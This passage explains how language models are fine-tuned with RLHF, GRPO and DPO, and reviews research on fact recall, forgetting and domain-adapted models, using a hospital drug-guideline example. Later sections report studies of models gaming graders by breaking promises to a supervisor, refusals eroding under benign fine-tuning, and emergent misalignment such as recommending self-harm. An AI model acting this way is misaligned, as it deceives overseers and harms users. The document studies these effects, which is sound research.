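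If one answer in 16 recommends drug B and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26. The rarer a success is, the more strongly training pushes the model towards it. If none of the 16 recommends B, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term can still change the weights. The same happens when all 16 are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

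Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between their rewards. So it cancels, which leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from a stored pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other:

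$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and is largest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In principle this avoids the sampling problem, because an expert can write "drug B" as the preferred answer even if the model would never say it. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can reduce the loss by making "drug A" much less likely, while "drug B" stays improbable and some third drug becomes more likely instead.

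### Replacing the human raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have found several substitutes. Another language model can compare the answers using written criteria. In medicine, experts commonly write a rubric for each prompt, which a model then uses to mark the answer. Where a question has a definite answer, developers can use a verifiable reward, such as a check against an answer key. These substitutes change only the source of $r$ in the calculation. They also go out of date, as human preferences do. Training with an answer key that still lists drug A will push the model towards drug A.

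Even checking a reply against a key takes some judgement. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions with two versions of the reward. When a reply had to match the key exactly, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, rose from 30.2% to 32.1%. When a larger model judged whether the reply meant the same as the key, accuracy reached 46.4%. Exact matching had marked many correct replies wrong, which left too few rewards to learn from. The AI judge agreed with human markers on 92% of 200 sampled replies and accepted none that the markers had rejected.

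### Whether reinforcement learning can bring out facts

Yang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves plain recall. Their models had to answer factual questions in a few words, without reasoning first or consulting documents. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and four sets of questions. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so a model could not do better on the test just by memorising the training answers.

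They compared GRPO with three alternatives. SFT trained on the correct answers. DPO trained on pairs made of the correct answer and the model's most frequent wrong one. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from the current model, kept a correct one for each question and fine-tuned on it. The figures below are averages over the three models, calculated from their separate results.

| Accuracy (%) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
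|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 27% of its starting value across all twelve pairings of model and question set, but the gains varied widely. On Natural Questions, the gain was above 50% for every model. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, SFT came within 1.3 points of reinforcement learning, and with the Qwen model the two practically tied. No method helped on SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard. Without SimpleQA, the average relative gain would be about 36%.

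DPO barely changed accuracy on new questions, even though it learned from both correct and wrong answers. Rejection fine-tuning, which sampled from the current model but learned only from successes, did better than DPO on three of the four sets but fell far short of reinforcement learning on the first two. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from combining fresh samples with negative feedback. That fits the results, although the methods also differed in how much training they involved.

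To find out which facts reinforcement learning had helped the model recall, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model and counted the correct ones. They then considered only the Natural Questions items that the original model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. The trained model answered about 52% of these correctly when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, about 84% when 65 or more had been right, and between 6% and 13% when none had.

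This is roughly the pattern in the worked example, where likelier answers were easier to promote. The last group, which scored zero, is not necessarily an exception, because 128 samples will miss an answer with a probability of 1% about 28% of the time, and training in the worked example raised such an answer to 0.60. The group must therefore contain some answers of that kind and others that are out of reach. Some of the 6–13% may also be lucky guesses.

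A second test compared the models on several attempts at each question. The trained model did about as well with one or two attempts as the original did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts the gap was much smaller, so the original model could already produce most of the answers that training had made reliable. Yang and colleagues describe this as moving correct answers up from the tail of the distribution, and do not think training added new facts. The evidence supports them, though a model given 256 attempts could also guess some short answers by chance.

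The team also sorted the training questions by the same count and trained separate models on equally large subsets. Surprisingly, training only on questions the original model had answered correctly in none of 128 samples, about 18% of the data, gave 83% of the full gain. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples gave 70%, and those with 65 or more only 31%. The model could still learn from questions it had never got right because training sampled so many answers to them. Each question got five samples in each of eight passes, or 40 in all, so about 1,800 such questions would produce some 72,000 answers. Even if only one in a thousand was right at first, there would be dozens of correct answers, and GRPO gives each rare success a large advantage. The penalty hardly limited their effect, since $\beta$ was 0.001.

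This stops working on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% correct and had only 2,000 training questions, so correct samples were too rare for training to build on. Before paying for any training, the hospital could check whether it has the same problem by asking its model the question a few hundred times and counting how often it recommends drug B.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tried the same idea on a model that reasons before it answers. They first found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall in four reasoning models by an average of 0.8 points, but did not reliably help with mathematics. They took this as a sign that earlier training had taught the models to reason well when doing mathematics but not when recalling facts. So they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA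 questions and rewarded it for correct final answers.

The share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched the key rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of that gain came from format, as the share rose only from 60.1% to 70.0% on a looser measure that extracts the answer from the reply before checking it. The model also improved on question sets it had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own successful reasoning gave smaller gains, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA and 31.5% on Natural Questions. The SimpleQA score again barely changed, from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance.

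It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and on questions it newly got right, it often just stated the answer sooner. This looks more like a change in which answer the model produces first than a better search through memory, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found when the model did no reasoning.

### When the reward is wrong

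RLHF proper rewards answers that raters like, whereas the discussion so far assumes that the reward goes to correct answers. OpenAI's screening test for contractors measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful text, but not their knowledge of pharmacology. A rater who cannot check a claim about drug B has to judge the answer by how it reads.

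The optimum can turn a small error of this kind into a large one. Suppose 60% of raters learned the old guideline and prefer the answer that recommends drug A to the one that recommends drug B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.2} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6. A model that initially recommended the two drugs equally often would end up recommending A 88% of the time.

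Errors also grow as training goes on, because the model drifts towards whatever answers the reward model overrates. Measuring this with people would take a great many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-weight reward model stand in for them. Its preferences served as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The true reward first rose and then fell, while the score the model was training on went on rising. For reinforcement learning the true reward followed

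$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. In these experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model went but got no more true reward out of the same distance. DPO is not immune either: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods with no separate reward model.

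More comparisons help, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation gains nothing and risks harm. They tested the effect of $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people. The formula fitted well, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several settings. If the gain does grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. A hospital that wants better answers about one guideline would probably gain more from finding raters who know the guideline than from collecting more comparisons.

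A model may also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) used copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

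A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore affected its behaviour far more later in training, and the team found a similar trend across 14 sets of coding tasks. The study concerned automated graders, so it provides little direct evidence about models trained on human preferences, and the released o3 had further training. The worry still applies to medical rubrics. A model of this kind would recommend drug B because it expects the rubric to reward that, and it would be hard to predict from its marks how it would behave when nobody is marking.

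### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on the model's own samples preserves more of its existing abilities than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with SFT and with GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of versions of each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

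The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to where the training answers come from. A task usually has many acceptable answers. Training a model on its own correct answers favors those it was already likely to give, while an outside expert's answers may be equally correct but much further from the model's original ones. In the image network, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning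 did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, and it mostly remained when they removed the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each training pass reduced the forgetting substantially and takes less computation than full reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a partial explanation using a simple mathematical model, in which even correct examples disturb earlier learning if training also fits their incidental style.

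Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation until Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pretraining text into the last stage of training. The comparisons with SFT also involved skills and stable knowledge, with an automatic check as the reward. There may be many good ways to solve an equation, and reinforcement learning can favour the one closest to what the model already does. A changed fact leaves much less freedom, because every correct answer to the doctor's question has to name drug B.

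## What domain fine-tuning gains and what it loses

The hospital may not need to train a model itself, because companies and universities have already adapted many general models to medicine, finance and law. These adapted models often beat the models they were built from but still lose to newer general models. Comparing an adapted model with its starting model therefore shows what the adaptation did, but deciding whether to use it requires a comparison with the best general models available at the time.

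### Medical models

In 2023 the best-known medical model was Med-PaLM 2, a general model that Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recounts how a prompting method called Medprompt soon let a general model match or beat specialised medical fine-tuning on standard benchmarks, without any change to the model's weights. Medprompt picked worked examples to suit each question, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined answers from several runs that listed the options in different orders.

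Developers of smaller, open medical models mostly used continued pretraining on biomedical articles, sometimes adding exam questions and conversations. They typically reported gains, but often without a fair comparison. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the exact models they were adapted from. Because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another, they chose a prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. They counted a difference only if it was too large to attribute to the choice of test questions.

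| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Many of the medical models' losses seem to have come from the form of their answers. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, those losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6% on knowledge questions asked without examples. The two clearest winners on clinical notes, Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel, probably gained some of their advantage by simply learning to answer questions. Both were trained partly on conversations, starting from a version of Llama 2 that had never learned to follow instructions. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned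 both models in each pair on the test's own training questions. The medical versions then kept an average lead of 1.6% on knowledge questions and had no consistent lead on clinical notes.

More recent medical models compare better with the general models they were trained from. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and gave each a win rate, based on how often it beat the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 4B scored 0.378, against 0.321 for Gemma 3 4B. Baichuan-M3, a medical version of Qwen3 235B, was slightly behind Qwen3 on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but well ahead on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

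Training recipes have probably improved since 2024, but the two studies also tested models differently. Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark, which may favour some models, but their marking accepted correct answers in unexpected formats, so it penalised medical models less for ignoring instructions. General models still scored highest in their tests, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on checkable questions and GPT-5.2 first on open-ended ones.

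Newer tests give the same ranking. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and the five proprietary general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, took the top five places. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu they averaged between 79% and 84%, while none of the open or medical models exceeded 60%. These rankings are useful to a buyer but are weak evidence of what fine-tuning does. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but cautions that the models also differed in age, scale and overall capability.

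A fine-tuned model's performance depends heavily on the age of the model it started from. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score in the comparison. A hospital that adapts a model therefore has to repeat the work on newer models, or its model may perform worse than one it could download for free.

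Small models tend to gain most. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three models on 7.3 million German medical documents they had gathered from the web, about 5.1 billion words. They then merged each trained model's weights with the original's to restore its ability to follow instructions. Average accuracy on four German medical tests rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and from 59.1% to 65.3% for a Qwen model of similar size. A 24-billion-weight Mistral model gained only three points, from 71.9% to 74.9%, but its original score was already higher than the final scores of both smaller models. The adapted models also sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers.

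Medical images are a partial exception to the lead of general models. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that its model beat Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, on every vision task but did worse on medical knowledge. However, *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on new photographs of wounds and found that neither version of MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3, while ChatGPT led with 72.5%.

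### Rubrics as tests and as rewards

Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of whether an answer would help a doctor. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, instead uses rubrics to grade replies in thousands of medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each rubric item has a criterion and a point value, which can be negative for things the answer should avoid. Doctors or a language model then decide which criteria the answer meets.

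The same marks can serve as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the key. With several criteria, a simple form of the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the hospital's rubric gives five points for recommending drug B, three for explaining how kidney disease affects the dose and two for listing side effects. An answer that recommends drug A but covers dose and side effects earns 0.5. So does an answer that says only "drug B". Reinforcement learning would treat the two as equally good, although the first could harm a patient. Taking off five points for recommending drug A would reduce that answer's reward to zero.

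Developers can also combine rubrics with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, cites work in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone. This would suit the hospital, which could check the drug's name against the current guideline and grade the rest of the answer with a rubric.

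### Finance and law

Bloomberg trained a financial model from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (*BloombergGPT*, 2023) assembled 363 billion tokens of financial documents, dated from March 2007 to July 2022, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Their model had 50 billion weights and trained on 569 billion of those tokens. On financial tasks, it beat the existing models they tested by wide margins. *FinGPT* (2023) put the cost of training it at $2.67 million and warned that it could soon become outdated because financial markets change quickly.

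OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, overtook BloombergGPT on most tasks within months. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published scores with their own tests of GPT-4, and included small models trained for a single task. The scores below are percentages. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which penalizes both missed answers and false alarms.

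| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named subject | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT by the widest margins on the sentiment of financial news (35 points) and on calculation (33 points), which depends more on general reasoning than on having read financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding names, but that test had only 98 samples. The single-task models were far ahead at sorting headlines and finding names, but their performance depended heavily on the text they were trained on. The name-finder scored 82.7% after training on similar financial agreements and 17.2% after training on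 general text.

Fine-tuning newer models for finance has not clearly changed this. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), two 7-billion-weight financial models, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1, were well behind the general Qwen3-8B at finding errors in financial documents. Training on related tasks, such as answering questions and summarising, had not taught them to spot errors. An in-house specialist system from the company Samaya did beat a general model in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of investment research with 220 expert-written queries. It scored 56%, while Claude Fable 5 with open-source tools scored 49.2% at about 2.2 times the cost. But a complete system can also gain from better search and tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

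The SaulLM family is the largest published effort to adapt language models to law. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) adapted two general Mixtral models, with 54 and 141 billion weights, in three stages. First, they continued pretraining on about 520 billion tokens of legal text, most of it from the web. They mixed in about 2% general text to limit forgetting and 5% mathematics to preserve reasoning. Next, they used supervised fine-tuning on about a million general instructions and some artificial legal conversations. Finally, they applied DPO, using a Mixtral model to choose the better of two answers to invented legal problems.

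On LegalBench-Instruct, a test of six kinds of legal reasoning, each legal model beat the Mixtral model of the same size, and the team reports that the legal models also beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4. The same team created this version of the test for its earlier *SaulLM-7B* (2024) by simplifying the prompts and specifying the answer format. DPO improved between 37.5% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the category. Colombo and colleagues also suggested that applying their recipe to Llama 3 70B, a newer general model, might beat their own best result.

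### Where fine-tuning still pays

Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage on narrow tasks with a fixed answer format. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a small model called Olava Extract extracted 26 kinds of information from contracts. Its overall F1 was 0.842, 0.022 above that of the best frontier model. It led outright on only five of the 26 fields, but a small model that just matches much larger ones is still useful if it is cheaper to run.

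Fine-tuning is also useful for local procedures, which a general model has had no chance to learn. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that learned to sort patients' messages according to one hospital's rules. It beat both a general model and a medical model with 7 billion weights, neither of which had been given the hospital's data. Those models might have done better with the rules in their prompts. The smaller model can also run on the hospital's own computers, and Doll and colleagues give data protection as a reason for German hospitals to prefer such models.

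Lower cost can justify fine-tuning even when quality is similar. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in its comparison. MedGemma also lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. Teaching a model house style takes few examples, since format errors levelled off after about 100 in experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues. When a program can check the result, as with a dose calculation, reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at tasks it already gets right some of the time.

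Choosing a drug for a condition is a worse candidate for fine-tuning than sorting messages, even though it has a fixed form and a checkable answer. The hospital sets the sorting rules, so it knows when they change and can retrain a very small model quickly. But a guideline committee can change the first-line drug at any time, and the hospital would then have to find and correct every training answer that depends on it.

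### Weaker refusals

General assistants learn to refuse some requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. Further training can weaken those refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect with ordinary, widely used datasets, though harmful data weakened refusals more.

A larger experiment suggests that the style of the data matters. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models on harmless datasets, with three runs per model on each dataset. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Dolly, a similar collection, weakened refusals in 18 runs, and a set of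 coding instructions did so in 15. Datasets built around a single task mostly had little effect, but one set of school mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and the resulting models complied with 41–84% of harmful requests.

Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed harmful compliance, typically by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26, so a safe result from one run does not guarantee a safe result from another. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but training had weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

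Medical data can have this effect too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on medical exam questions substantially reduced refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that single-task data is mostly safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the models they were built from and found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, while UltraMedical was safer. It suggests that the losses occur because training on clinical questions rewards compliance and nothing in the data calls for a refusal. The hospital's own examples would have the same bias, because every doctor in them gets a helpful reply.

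RefusalGuard preserves the internal patterns linked to refusal while the rest of the model learns the task. It kept more of the refusals than ordinary LoRA did, but its scores on the task were slightly lower.

### Emergent misalignment

Bad training data can also cause harm outside the domain it covers. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Examples from later experiments include recommending self-harm and expressing a wish to take over the world.

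Fine-tuning on wrong professional advice also causes misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this with 6,000 generated questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. GPT-4o wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Every set of wrong answers produced more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone screening medical training data, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

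Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread to other subjects. One explanation is that the model learns to play a malicious character and then answers every kind of question as that character. Another is that training can more easily make a model behave badly in general than only on medical questions.

The size of the emergent misalignment effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to details such as the length of the training answers. A difference in answer length explained most of the improvement that a few good examples seemed to produce almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for identical answers can shift substantially with the choice of judge and threshold. It also separates emergent misalignment from lost refusals, since a model can become more willing to help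 with harmful requests without volunteering harmful advice.

Several countermeasures reduce the problem:

| Countermeasure | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Make half the training data ordinary chat | Only one of six models stayed significantly misaligned, at 18% | May leave misalignment on prompts like the training data |
| Stop training early | On average, 93% of the task learned before misalignment appeared | In one run, only 75% |
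| Block the internal features linked to misalignment | Up to 95% less misalignment, with no loss on the task | Misalignment returned with prolonged training |

The figures on mixed data come from *Activation Oracles* (2025), which used Qwen and Gemma models and three kinds of bad advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested early stopping by saving copies of models as they learned to write insecure code, and found similar patterns with medical data. The average from that paper covers only the seven runs in which misalignment appeared. The blocking method is from *BLOCK-EM* (2026), whose evidence suggests that prolonged training bypasses the block through other features or layers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a comparison of several training-time defences, including a KL penalty and added safe data. None of them let a model fully learn the narrow behaviour while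 preventing broad misalignment.

A model can also score well after one of these treatments and still be misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or training on good data afterwards, removed the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. A hospital therefore needs to test its assistant with clinical questions too, because a standard safety test could miss a fault that appears when a doctor asks one.

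Old training answers that recommend drug A are wrong in a different way, because they were correct when written. *Knowingly Wrong* links misalignment to training a model against its own beliefs. If that is the cause, these answers should pose little risk of emergent misalignment to a model with a cutoff before March, which has no reason to think them wrong. They would pose more risk to a newer model that knows about the switch to drug B. A few of them among thousands of sound answers are unlikely to have the same effect as a dataset made entirely of bad advice, but they would still make either model more likely to recommend the wrong drug.

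## How a new fact gets into the weights

Replacing drug A with drug B in the training answers does not guarantee that the model will recommend drug B. A model usually has to be trained on a fact many times, in varied wording, before it can state it in reply to an ordinary question. Training once on a single sentence changes the weights only slightly, and most of that change may affect the model's predictions only on text that closely resembles the sentence.

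### Reciting a text without being able to use it

After training on a new guideline that recommends drug B instead of drug A, a model can complete the guideline's sentence correctly and still answer "drug A" when a doctor asks which to use. It may have learned to predict "B" from nearby words in the guideline that the doctor's question does not contain.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize text and still fail to answer most questions about it. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work, and wrote one six-sentence biography per person. After 540 training passes over these biographies alone, a small model could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered an average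 of 9.7% correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name. A larger model and 1,350 passes did not solve the problem.

Five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Five wordings with the same sentence order gave only 41%, and one wording with its sentences shuffled five ways gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birthday and this degree works at this company, which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the person's name. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier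 was right almost every time before the model had processed any of the six facts, because the model had linked the employer directly to the name.

A single copy of a guideline is like the single biography, since it states each recommendation once or twice, in a fixed order. Repeating the same file during training adds exposures without varying the wording or order.

The number of exposures also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100. These figures come from models filled to capacity, so a large model with spare capacity may need fewer exposures to learn one extra fact. Junk text in the training data can greatly reduce how much a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models exposed to each useful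 fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

### Learning to answer different kinds of request

A model that can recite a fact but fails a question about it may have learned the fact only weakly, or may not have learned to retrieve it from that kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations by training a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). Another copy trained on the same capitals written as statements and in four other forms, such as a question and a line of dialogue. In the second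 stage, both copies trained on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The researchers then asked both copies for 300 of the new capitals in several ways.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

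Both copies had the same training on the new capitals and could complete the original statement almost perfectly, so the difference on the other requests must come from the first stage. Even with a second stage four times as long, the statements-only copy still scored zero on the request beginning with a dash.

The missing answers were still in the model's weights. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a request that worked, accuracy on the dash form rose from zero to 96.3%. First-stage training on incorrect capitals also raised average accuracy on the second and third requests in the table from 1.2% to 68.1%, and first-stage training on currencies raised it to 94.4%. The model mostly carried over a way of responding to requests from the first stage, which it could apply to facts it learned later.

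A hospital's model would probably do better than the statements-only copy, because a chat model has already trained on many kinds of question. Even without special preparation, the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the dash form. But the last two rows of the table show that training on some forms does not prepare a model for all of them. A doctor may type "first-line tx?" instead of a full sentence, so the supplier should test the model on requests as doctors write them.

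These results also weaken the conclusion that memorised text is useless. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that later training likewise made memorised facts usable in models that already had general language training. The models memorised 100 facts for each of five relations, then were trained on ten question prompts for half of those facts. They learned what the relations meant and could apply them to prompts in other languages. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained only on biographies, which may be why later fine-tuning could not make their memorised facts usable.

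### The reversal curse

Varied wording does not teach a model to recall a fact in reverse if every version states the fact in the same direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts of the form "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For facts that put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. In that reverse test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

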